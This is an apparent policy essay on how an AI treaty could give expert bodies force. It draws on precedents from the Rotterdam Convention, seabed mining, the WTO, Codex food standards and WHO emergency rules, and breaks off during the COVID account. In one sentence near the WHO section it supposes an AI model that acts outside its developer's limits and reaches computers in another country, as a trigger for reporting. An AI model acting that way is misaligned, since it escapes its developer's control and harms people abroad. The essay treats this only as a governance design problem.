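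The states that block the listing have changed. Canada, then an exporter, opposed it in 2006 and again in 2011, when Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam also declared problems with it (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada and Ukraine now support it. In 2025, 33 states and the EU spoke in favour, six states opposed it, and Zimbabwe asked for a delay.

*BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) records why some countries opposed listing chrysotile. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that it was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Belarus and India said chrysotile was important to their economies. A determinative clause would have ruled out the claims about evidence, but not the economic objections. Because the conference needs consensus, a single economic objection could still have blocked the listing.

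Chrysotile is the longest-running of several such cases. The 2025 conference considered ten chemicals and listed two, the pesticides fenthion and carbosulfan, after about a decade of delay. Once the last objector gives way, a listing takes effect quickly. The carbosulfan decision bound every party from 22 October, less than six months after the conference (Rotterdam Convention, 2025). The other eight chemicals went back on the agenda for 2027, including chlorpyrifos, which the Stockholm conference had banned on 4 May. On 8 May, largely the same governments could not agree even to share information about chlorpyrifos when it is traded, and Russia disputed that it met the criteria.

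Supporters of listing have tried to change the consensus rule. In 2023 a group of states proposed a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. States that accepted the annex could have added chemicals to it by vote. The amendment needed three quarters of the votes. *UN Convention Defiled*, by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen, quotes the result as 92 votes out of 132, or 70 per cent, which was seven votes short. The United States, which attended as an observer, warned that abandoning consensus would set a "troubling precedent".

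An AI treaty with excellent experts and a consensus rule would probably produce the same deadlock. A state with a developer just above a proposed threshold could accept the experts' finding and still refuse to lower the limit. The drafters would do better to settle for a less powerful panel and a voting rule that doesn't let one government block a decision.

### Disputes over what counts as technical

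Some governments at the Rotterdam conference argued that the experts had asked the wrong question. According to the conference's draft report (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), one representative objected to the finding on certain formulations of paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller. The representative said that the evaluation fell below minimum scientific standards, partly because it attributed to the product a risk that came from people using protective equipment incorrectly, despite clear instructions on the label.

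Whether paraquat poisons farm workers who lack proper protection is a factual question, but regulators make a policy choice when they decide whether to judge a product by its intended use or its actual use. The convention's drafters chose actual conditions of use for paraquat and similar formulations, but the argument continued. Testers of AI models face a similar choice, because a model may refuse dangerous requests until someone removes its safeguards. An AI treaty that made test results decisive would need to specify whether experts should test models with their safeguards, without them, or both. If governments left that choice to the experts, a state that disliked a result could accuse the experts of presenting a policy decision as science.

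Other disputes arise because people outside the treaty use the findings. Brazil told the 2025 conference that listing no longer meant only sharing information. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and WHO treat a pesticide's listing in Annex III as one sign that it is highly hazardous, and private certification schemes then use the list to justify bans, which can shut farmers out of export markets. The EU cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affected prices or trade, and observers pointed out that major certifiers had already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous. Brazil may have overstated the effect, but governments will contest findings they expect to hurt their exporters.

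Brazil wanted a permanent committee to monitor how well the convention worked, including the stages before listing. Several representatives said this could undermine the Chemical Review Committee, and the conference did not create it. Governments can also weaken experts in less visible ways. The review committee's chair told the conference that its meetings had become shorter while notifications accumulated. At the same conference, two states blocked Central and Eastern Europe's nominees, so the region elected no new members to either the Stockholm or the Rotterdam committee.

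A finding that an AI model was dangerous could affect its developer's share price, insurance and government contracts before any council had voted. Companies and their governments would therefore have reason to dispute the tests, the choice of experts and the wording of each report, even if the treaty imposed no restrictions as a result. Drafters could reduce these disputes by setting the test method before anyone knew which models would fail, and by requiring any state that voted against action to publish reasons consistent with the finding. That state would then have to admit publicly that it had chosen to tolerate the danger.

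## Expert recommendations that stand unless overturned

Under default approval, an expert recommendation stands unless enough governments vote to stop it, whereas WHO's experts need governments' votes to bring a drug under control. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses default approval for deep-sea mining, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a stronger version for trade disputes. The convention also created a commission of earth scientists whose recommendations no political body votes on.

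### How scientists help to fix the edge of a continental shelf

Every coastal state has exclusive rights to the minerals of the seabed out to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and further if its continental margin, the underwater extension of its land, continues beyond that. To find the margin's edge, the state locates the foot of the continental slope, normally where the gradient at the base changes most. It may then go 60 nautical miles further, or as far as the sediment is thick enough. Usually the limit of its rights must also lie within 350 nautical miles of the coast or within 100 nautical miles of the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep.

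A coastal state sends data on its continental shelf to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, which has 21 elected specialists in geology, geophysics or hydrography. Seven of them usually examine the data and question the state's scientists, and the full commission then approves recommendations by a two-thirds majority. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, reproduced in IMOA's *Article 76*, limits that the state sets "on the basis of these recommendations" are final and binding.

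The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf can recommend where a state's shelf ends, but it cannot draw the line itself. A state can publish a line that departs from the recommendations, though other states may not have to respect it. Nobody has settled how closely the line must follow them. In 2014 Japan set limits near Oki-no-Tori-Shima, a pair of uninhabited rocks in the Pacific, that were partly broader than the commission had recommended two years earlier.

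The commission also has no power over boundaries between neighbouring states, and it avoids areas in dispute. China and South Korea questioned whether Oki-no-Tori-Shima could generate a continental shelf, so the commission made no recommendation on one region whose status depended on the answer.

The commission finds it harder to avoid interpreting the convention. Britain claimed a large area around Ascension Island, a volcanic island in the Atlantic, and the commission rejected the claim in 2010. *Disagreements between the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf (CLCS)* (Woker, 2024) recounts that the two sides disagreed about the meaning of "natural prolongation", the convention's term for the land's extension under the sea. Britain argued that this was a question of law, on which geologists had no special authority.

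A state that disagrees is supposed to make a revised or new submission within a reasonable time. This can resolve a scientific disagreement, because the state can collect more data, but it is much less useful for a legal one, because the state would be repeating its arguments to the same body. The United Nations' *Submissions to the CLCS* lists no revised submission from Britain.

### Iceland's sixteen-year submission

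Iceland did use the procedure to persuade the commission to change its position. Its claim concerned the Reykjanes Ridge, part of the undersea mountain chain that runs down the middle of the Atlantic. If the ridge was a natural component of Iceland's continental margin, Iceland could use the depth limit to claim seabed more than 350 nautical miles from its coast.

Iceland submitted its data in April 2009. The seven-member subcommission agreed in February 2014 that the ridge qualified. The full Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf amended the recommendations before approving them in March 2016, according to its *Summary of Recommendations* (2016). Iceland explained in its revised submission of March 2021 that the commission had found the evidence inconclusive, so it endorsed only points within 350 nautical miles.

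That submission contained new survey data and cited a 2019 Norwegian case in which the commission had accepted that a mid-ocean ridge could qualify if a volcanic hotspot strongly influenced it. A new subcommission began work in July 2023 and met Iceland's delegation nine times. It presented its conclusions on 30 October 2024, and Iceland agreed with them the next day. The full commission approved the recommendations, again with amendments, on 12 March 2025, according to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf's *Summary of Recommendations* (2025). The recommended limits lie more than 1,000 kilometres from Iceland, according to the Institute of Earth Sciences' *Friday seminars* (2025).

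The experts changed their answer when they had better evidence, and governments did not have to renegotiate anything. But Iceland waited sixteen years, and other states have waited longer. Mexico submitted data on part of the Gulf of Mexico in December 2011, and the commission did not form a subcommission to examine it until 2025. Of the 98 original submissions on the United Nations list, 49 still have no subcommission, in some cases because of a territorial dispute. In *Agenda Item 10(a)*, a statement for India, Kurian (2026) called the waiting period a concern and also mentioned vacancies, working space and members' conditions of service.

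The commission has issued 44 sets of recommendations, and states have deposited final limits after only 13 of them. States have not necessarily rejected the rest, since some are waiting for boundary talks with neighbours. A similar body for AI would need full-time staff and a deadline, because an AI model can be obsolete within a year, whereas Iceland's ridge barely changed in sixteen years.

### How two states could outvote thirty-four

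Under the convention, the seabed beyond every national continental shelf is "the common heritage of mankind". The International Seabed Authority controls mining there. A company that wants to explore or mine needs a state to sponsor it and must submit a plan of work, which the authority's Legal and Technical Commission reviews. Governments nominate the commission's members. The authority's political body, a Council of 36 states, elects them and decides on the plan.

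The *Agreement relating to the implementation of part XI* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1994) is a treaty that revised the convention's rules on mining. It requires the Council to approve a plan the commission recommends unless two thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers. If the Council does nothing within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

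The chambers are groups of states with similar interests. One contains four large consumers or importers of the minerals, a second contains four of the largest investors in seabed mining, and a third contains four major exporters. The last chamber consists of the developing countries that hold the remaining seats.

Suppose that all 36 members vote and 34 want to reject a plan, far more than the 24 needed for two thirds. But the two states that support the plan are both in the investors' chamber, which splits two against two. That chamber has no majority for rejection, so the Council has to approve the plan.

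If the experts had instead recommended refusal or made no recommendation, the Council could have approved the plan only by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, provided no chamber had a majority against it.

| Council vote on the plan | If the experts recommended approval | If they recommended refusal or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 34 against, 2 investors in favour | Approved | Refused |
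| 20 against, 16 in favour | Approved | Refused |
| 20 in favour, 16 against | Approved | Refused |
| 34 in favour, 2 investors against | Approved | Approved |
| No decision within 60 days | Approved | Not approved |

In most of these cases, the outcome follows the experts' recommendation, whether it was "yes" or "no". But a "yes" is harder to overturn than a "no". When two investors disagree, thirty-four states can overrule the experts' "no" but not their "yes".

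The commission decides by a simple majority of members voting. In its February and March 2026 session, 33 of its 41 members took part, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes first part of 31st session* (2026). At that attendance, 17 experts and two governments could secure approval for a mine that 34 governments opposed.

The 1982 text favoured miners even more, since it required consensus to reject a plan the experts had recommended. The 1994 agreement made rejection easier as part of a wider bargain to bring industrialised countries into the convention. The authority has issued about 30 contracts so far, all for exploration, and the Council appears never to have needed to count votes by chamber.

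### Secrecy and the bias towards approval

Environmental groups such as Greenpeace and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition mainly object that the commission holds most of its meetings in private and sees contractors' reports that neither the public nor most governments can read. Critics also argue that the voting rule favours mining, and point out that the authority has not turned down applications to explore.

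The secrecy has a legal basis, because the convention forbids members to disclose industrial secrets. Defenders add that the authority has published contractors' environmental data in a database since 2019, and that the commission holds some open meetings. They also say the record of approvals is misleading, because the commission questions applicants and has them revise weak plans before it makes a recommendation.

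That is a fair answer to the statistic, but it makes the secrecy more serious. If the real scrutiny happens while the commission questions an applicant, outsiders need to see at least some of the questions and replies to judge how good it was. The voting rule makes this more important, because a Council member who doubts a recommendation has to persuade two thirds of the Council and a majority in every chamber, usually within 60 days and without having seen all the evidence. An AI panel would have a similar problem with confidential model tests. It could publish its reasoning and test results while withholding details that would help a competitor or an attacker.

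Some supporters of default approval defend its bias toward approving plans. They argue that a company may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars exploring an area before it can mine, and will hesitate to do so if any later majority of governments can refuse permission. This argument is reasonable when governments have decided they want the industry. But many governments now want a pause or moratorium on seabed mining, and the rule makes it difficult for them to reject individual plans.

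### Mining licensed outside the authority

The 1994 agreement has another default for when governments are slow to write rules. A state whose company intends to apply to mine can request regulations, and the Council then has two years to adopt them. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the mining plan anyway, using the convention's general principles and any provisional rules.

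Nauru, a small Pacific state, made such a request in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 without regulations in place. Governments disagreed about whether the wording obliged the Council to approve a plan or only to consider it.

The company then avoided the question by turning to the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, and within days The Metals Company's US subsidiary applied for one. The United States has never joined the convention, and it regards seabed mining as a freedom open to all states. Leticia Carvalho, the authority's secretary-general, replied that mining outside the authority would violate international law. PTV News' *Nations advance ocean protection, vow to defend seabed* reported that leaders at a UN ocean conference in June also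 criticised the American plan.

In July 2025 the Council of the International Seabed Authority asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether the authority's contractors were complying with their contracts. The United States carried on, and in January 2026 its ocean agency began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time. The authority still had no mining regulations in mid-2026, when the commission asked the Council for guidance on matters linked to the draft regulations, according to the authority's *Legal and Technical Commission concludes second part of 31st session* (2026).

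The authority has few means of stopping a company that seeks mining rights outside the system. Its budget for 2025 and 2026 is $26.4 million, and by the end of March 2026 members had paid only 54 per cent of their 2026 contributions, according to the International Seabed Authority (2026). The convention does forbid its parties to recognise mining rights obtained outside the system. This could matter because The Metals Company has relied on a Swiss-based ship operator and planned to use a Japanese smelter, and Switzerland and Japan are both parties.

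The company went outside the system even though the default approval rule strongly favoured it. A company gains little from an easy vote if it does not know what royalties it will pay or what environmental rules it must follow. Similarly, if an AI treaty had a fast approval procedure but no agreed tests, developers might seek permission from a government outside the treaty. They could move a training run more easily than a mining company could replace its ships and smelter.

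### Reverse consensus at the WTO

Before 1995, governments could adopt a ruling in a trade dispute only by consensus, so the country that lost could block it. The European Community did this in 1993 and 1994, when panels ruled against its restrictions on banana imports.

The founders of the WTO reversed the rule. Governments sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body now adopt a ruling unless they agree by consensus to reject it, so the winning country can protect the ruling just by objecting to its rejection. In 1997 the European Community lost another case about bananas and could not stop the ruling from taking effect. The reverse consensus rule also applies if the loser fails to comply and the winner asks for permission to retaliate, for example with tariffs.

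Under the WTO's reverse consensus rule, a ruling is adopted unless members agree by consensus to reject it, which they have never done. This is as close as default approval can come to letting experts decide. The people who write the rulings settle legal disputes and do not usually assess scientific risks, but the rule would work the same way for a panel of scientists.

### How the United States disabled the appeals body

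A government that loses before a WTO panel may appeal to the Appellate Body, which is meant to have seven members who serve four-year terms. Three of them hear each case. Under reverse consensus, their rulings stand unless governments agree by consensus to reject them. But governments appoint the members by ordinary consensus, so any country can block an appointment.

The United States blocked one member's reappointment in 2016 and began blocking all appointments in 2017. Two of the last three members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few members to hear a new case. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

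The rule on adopting rulings did not change, but a losing country could in effect block a ruling by appealing it, as it could before 1995 without an appeal. The WTO cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and because the Appellate Body has no members, an appeal stays pending indefinitely. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same the following month after losing cases about its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

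American officials of both parties complained that the Appellate Body had gone beyond what governments agreed to, treated its past rulings as precedents and missed its 90-day deadline. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism. Governments had no realistic way to overturn a ruling they thought was wrong, so an unhappy government had a strong reason to veto appointments to the body. A less rigid rule, such as letting three quarters of members reject a ruling, might have given the United States another way to act on its complaints. But it might have made no difference, because the United States would still have needed many allies to win such a vote.

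In 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members set up a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, agreeing to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The arrangement does not cover disputes with countries that have not joined, including the United States.

An AI treaty that protects expert recommendations should similarly protect the process of choosing the experts. Governments could fill seats by majority vote, or members could stay until their successors take office. The treaty should also specify what happens to pending cases if the expert body has too few members to act.

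### Whether the default is to permit or to pause

When a recommendation or ruling stands unless overturned, delay and disagreement help whoever it favours. At the International Seabed Authority, they help the miner once the experts have recommended approving a mine. At the WTO, they help the country that won the ruling, as long as nobody can block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members.

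In the hypothetical AI treaty, a company might ask to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold. If the default is "permit", the company may start after 60 days unless the council votes to stop it, but if the default is "pause", it must wait until the council or the expert body gives permission.

| Event | Default of "permit" | Default of "pause" |
|---|---|---|
| The council cannot agree | Training starts | Training waits |
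| The experts need another month to finish their tests | Training starts | Training waits |
| The company withholds test results | Training starts unless the council acts | Training waits |
| One state blocks appointments to the expert body | Training starts | Training waits |

Two treaties could have the same experts, tests and voting majority but different defaults. If the default is "permit", a government that wants its companies to train freely gains by leaving the expert body empty. If the default is "pause", the same government wants the body to have enough members to act, but a rival could hold up those companies by blocking appointments. Drafters who choose "pause" therefore have even more reason to remove the veto over appointments.

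The argument for "pause" is that wrongly delaying a training run is easier to correct than wrongly allowing one. A company can start a delayed run later, but a model that someone has copied or released is hard to take back. The drawbacks are that useful models would arrive late and that a slow expert body could drive developers or whole countries out of the treaty. A sensible compromise would be to reserve "pause" for the few training runs above a high threshold and let smaller ones go ahead after notice.

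Drafters should also check what happens when a time limit expires. A treaty might delay a training run for 90 days while experts examine it, then allow the run to start unless the council objects. Governments could present that as a pause, but if the council were deadlocked, the run could start once the 90 days were over.

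## Outside standards that a treaty makes the legal test

Treaties created the expert bodies for seabed mining and trade disputes. A treaty can also make an outside organisation's standard the legal test of conduct. The standard may have begun as voluntary advice, as the world's main food standards did.

### How voluntary food standards gained legal weight

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adopts standards on matters such as food additives, labels and drug residues in meat. Its member governments decide on the standards after committees of independent scientists advise them. For about three decades, any government could ignore a Codex standard without giving a reason.

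That changed on 1 January 1995, when the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* came into force. The agreement covers food safety and animal and plant health, and it names Codex as a source of international standards. Suppose Codex allows 10 micrograms of a drug in each kilogram of beef. If a country adopts the same limit, its rule is presumed lawful. A country that allows only 2 micrograms, or none, must be able to support its rule with a scientific assessment of the risk. If the evidence is insufficient, the country may adopt a provisional rule, but it must look for more evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.

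Codex standards are still not binding, but Pereira argues in *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* that they now strip national regulators of their discretion. The pressure falls almost entirely on regulators whose rules are stricter than Codex, because foreign exporters have no reason to complain about weaker ones.

### The beef hormones dispute

The European Community (EC), now the EU, started restricting growth hormones for livestock in 1981 and fully applied its ban on meat from treated animals in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service. The ban initially covered six hormones. Codex members voted down proposed standards for such hormones in 1991. In July 1995, six months after the WTO agreement took effect, they adopted standards for five of them by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. Wirth notes in *European Communities restrictions on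 imports of beef treated with hormones* (1998) that it was unusual for Codex to vote. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the WTO.

The agreement requires governments to "base" their rules on international standards. In 1997 a WTO panel interpreted this to mean that a rule had to give the same level of protection as the Codex standard. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading in January 1998 because it would have turned recommendations into binding norms. It would not assume that governments had accepted such a heavy duty without much clearer wording. It also held that governments have a right to choose a higher level of protection, and that this right is not merely an exception to a general duty to follow Codex.

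The EC still lost, because its ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The Appellate Body's test was fairly lenient. An assessment must reasonably support the rule, but it need not show any minimum level of risk. A government may use another country's assessment, follow a minority view among qualified scientists, and consider risks in "the real world where people live and work and die" as well as in the laboratory. But the EC's studies mostly concerned whether these hormones can cause cancer in general, rather than the effect of residues in meat from treated cattle.

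The EC lost even on the sixth hormone, for which Codex had no standard, because the duty to assess risk applies to every food safety rule. The close vote at Codex therefore affected the result less than the effort governments put into it suggests.

If a similar test applied to AI, a government could defend a strict limit without proving that most experts agreed with it. But the government would still need evidence about the kind of model it was restricting, because a general argument that AI may be dangerous would fail as the EC's cancer studies did.

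The EC did not lift the ban by its deadline of May 1999. In response, the United States imposed 100 per cent duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, according to the US trade representative's case history, *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*. In 2003 the EU revised its ban, making it permanent for one hormone and provisional for the other five. The Appellate Body reversed a panel's findings against the revised ban in 2008 but could not complete its own analysis, according to InforMEA, so the ban's legality remains unsettled.

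The EU has kept its ban throughout, but the two sides eventually made a deal on market access. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from untreated cattle in 2009. Under the US Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Union* (2019), American exporters receive 35,000 of the quota's 45,000 tonnes, phased in over seven years, and the United States refrains from imposing its duties. The parties must review the arrangement by December 2029.

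### Ractopamine and the two-vote majority

Governments had come to treat a Codex vote as the first stage of a trade dispute. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted Codex to set residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that keeps pigs lean, while the EU and China banned it. A Codex limit would make such bans easier to challenge, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained.

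Independent experts had found that residues within the proposed limits would not harm human health. Codex members nevertheless failed to agree in 2011, and the Office of the US Trade Representative complained in a statement that "political considerations" should not cloud the decisions of a food safety authority. In July 2012 the members adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

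In USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the American delegation presented the session's work as affirming the importance of science. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU agriculture ministers deplored the narrow majority behind the authorisation and stressed that the EU still prohibited such drugs. The Americans were right about what the experts had found. But opponents also objected to ractopamine's effects on animals and to the use of growth drugs in general, and a study of residues in meat cannot settle either objection.

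Codex's founders let it adopt standards by simple majority because those standards were meant as advice. The WTO's founders later gave the standards legal weight without changing the voting rule. Drafters of an AI treaty who borrow another body's standards should first check how that body votes, and perhaps accept only standards that passed by a large majority.

### The anti-doping list and the greenhouse gas guidelines

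The WTO agreement gives weight to new Codex standards as soon as Codex adopts them. Other treaties let governments decide on each new version.

| Outside standard | Who writes it | When a new version counts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex food standards | Governments, with scientific advice | As soon as Codex adopts it |
| Anti-doping list | The World Anti-Doping Agency | Unless two thirds of the treaty's parties object |
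| Greenhouse gas guidelines | Scientists, with governments' acceptance | Once the Paris Agreement's parties agree to use it |

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a private Swiss foundation that governments and the Olympic movement run jointly. Every year it updates its list of prohibited substances and methods, which is also an annex to UNESCO's 2005 convention against doping in sport. When WADA changes the list, UNESCO notifies the parties, and the change becomes part of the annex unless two thirds of them (roughly 127 of about 190) object within 45 days. A single state can also opt out of the change for itself.

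This is tacit acceptance of a text that no government drafted, and it can happen faster than the evidence allows. WADA banned meldonium, a heart drug, from 1 January 2016. By mid-April, well over a hundred athletes had tested positive, including the tennis player Maria Sharapova. WADA then acknowledged that scientists did not know enough about how long the drug stays in the body, and allowed leniency for athletes who might have stopped taking it before the ban. An AI body that added a new test to a treaty would need to know that laboratories could interpret the results.

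The Paris Agreement of 2015 uses an outside standard for measurement. Its parties must report their greenhouse gas emissions, and rules they agreed in 2018 require them to use the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the simplest method, a country multiplies an activity by an emission factor. If it has a million cows and the factor is 100 kilograms of methane per cow, it reports 100,000 tonnes. The IPCC's member governments accepted a refinement of the guidelines in 2019, but the Paris parties have made its use voluntary.

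The choice of factor can raise or lower a country's total without any change in its number of cows, although the guidelines do not limit emissions. A standard for counting compute could have the same effect. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to generate training data with an older model. If the standard counts both, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the invented treaty's threshold of 10²⁶, so the run needs inspectors. If a standards committee later drops generated data from the count, the same project falls below the threshold, even though no government has voted to change the limit. Drafters could avoid this by naming a dated version of the standard and requiring the parties' approval for later ones, as the Paris rules do.

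### The AI standards that exist

The main international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The published standards include a common vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work (ISO/IEC 42001) and rules for the auditors who certify it (ISO/IEC 42006). Those under development cover logging, human oversight, testing and the data that an incident report should contain. None of the major standards on the sheet mentions training compute or dangerous capabilities in its title.

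The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, which had published 18 AI standards and documents and was working on 35. In July 2026 they published EN 18286, on quality management, the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act (CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). Such a standard gains legal force in much the same way as a Codex standard. The European Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to comply with the matching part of the act. A company may comply in another way, but has to prove that it does.

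These standards would be of limited use for a frontier AI treaty. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, and leaves out the act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

The European standards have also been slow to arrive. The Commission made its first request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to save time, under which a draft that national members support at the enquiry stage can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with their comments in the next version. EN 18286 still appeared more than three years after the first request. A treaty can adopt an existing outside standard quickly, but writing a new one can take as long as negotiating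 an annex.

### Whether trade law already gives AI standards weight

A second WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, covers rules for products in general. Governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for such rules, unless a standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim. Peru relied on this clause to successfully challenge an EC rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although a Codex standard allowed the name for other species with a qualifier. In *European Communities* (2002), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard can count as a relevant international standard even if its makers did not adopt it by consensus. It also held that the complaining country must show that the standard would be effective and appropriate.

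ISO/IEC standards could therefore already have some legal weight. The European Commission has judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management because the standard and the act have fundamentally different concepts of risk. A country whose companies already held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could complain that the EU should have used the international standard. The EU would probably reply that the act protects people's health, safety and rights, while the standard mainly helps an organisation to manage risks to its own objectives. That seems a good defence, especially as the complaining country would bear the burden of proof.

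The agreement is also limited to goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet may count as a service, for which the WTO's rules on standards are looser. More importantly, trade law restrains governments that regulate, so a government that lets its developers train whatever they like breaks no WTO rule by ignoring an ISO/IEC standard. An AI treaty would have to make the standard a minimum, which the WTO agreements do not do.

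### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large technology companies dominated JTC 21. The Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no official figures, but that in a questionnaire the committee had circulated, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

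Outsiders therefore cannot check either claim. "Independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, and a head count would not show who wrote the drafts. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that important issues remained, including the lack of public access to agendas and minutes. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Her decision concerned the Commission's conduct and does not settle how much influence companies have.

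The Commission defends a central role for industry by saying that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the standards' main users. This argument is strong for a standard on logging, where engineers know what a system can record, but much weaker for a limit on training, where a company would be helping to decide whether its own next model was lawful.

Taking part is also expensive, and experts usually need an employer who will pay for years of meetings. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, lists 28 national delegates for AI standards, which many larger but poorer countries would struggle to match. The EU gives grants to groups that represent consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental interests in standard-setting, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC. The Commission acknowledges that these groups still find the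 cost and length of the process difficult. An AI treaty would need a similar fund for developing countries, or their governments would be bound by methods they had no realistic chance to influence.

An AI treaty could most safely use outside standards for methods, such as how to count compute, record a test or format an incident report. The limits should be in the treaty's own annex, where governments have to answer for them. Even for methods, the treaty could refuse to recognise a standard unless its authors had disclosed their employers and funding. That condition would currently exclude everything from JTC 21, but a committee that wanted its work to have legal force would have good reason to change its rules.

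## Expert warnings that trigger official action

An outside standard helps only with dangers its authors foresaw. For emergencies, some legal systems let an expert warning trigger official action. The main international example is the International Health Regulations, under which the head of WHO can declare a global health emergency. The closest example for frontier AI is the EU's AI Act, which lets a panel of scientists formally alert the regulator to a dangerous model.

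### What states must report to WHO

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. They are based on rules that WHO's members adopted in 1951. By the end of the century, those rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, was not covered. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any event that could spread disease across borders.

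Officials decide what to report with a chart in Annex 2. They must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For any other event of possible international concern, including one with no known cause, they answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
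- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. A few dozen patients with severe pneumonia of unknown cause would count as both serious and unusual, so a health ministry would have to report them before anyone had identified the virus. The amended text, which the Council of the EU reproduces, gives the ministry 24 hours from its assessment to notify WHO and requires it to report any measures it has taken.

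WHO can act on press reports and other outside sources without waiting for the government. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply to WHO's questions. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China picked up a notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked for information the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January.

The chart is a useful example for AI because officials can apply it before they understand the event. The US-China incident channel has no such agreed test, but negotiators could write one. For example, the test could require a government to report any AI model that has both acted outside its developer's limits and reached computers in another country.

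### Why the Director-General decides

Before a notified event can be declared an emergency, WHO's Director-General convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, most of them from a standing roster. The affected state presents its case and normally nominates at least one member. The committee advises on whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

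The Director-General then makes the final decision, which WHO says is made "with advice from external experts". The regulations also require the Director-General to weigh the affected state's information, the Annex 2 chart, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and to international traffic. The committee is therefore on the "advise" step of the scale.

There are good reasons to give this decision to one official. One person can decide within hours, while a vote among governments could take weeks and would give the affected state's allies a chance to delay it. The decision is also partly political, because a declaration can damage a country's economy before scientists know how dangerous the disease is. The Director-General, unlike the experts, answers to the World Health Assembly for that choice. But the Director-General depends on governments for funding and re-election, and may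 hesitate to embarrass a powerful one.

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters like screening, vaccination and travel. The regulations define these recommendations as non-binding advice, which lapses after three months unless the Director-General renews it. Governments would probably not have given one official so much discretion if that official could also order them to open or close their borders. A state may take stricter measures than WHO recommends, but if it refuses entry to travellers, for example, it must send WHO its health reasons within 48 hours.

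### COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022

The emergency committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency and objected that the regulations provided no level of alert below one. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, WHO knew of 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and almost all the members favoured a declaration. Tedros declared an emergency that day.

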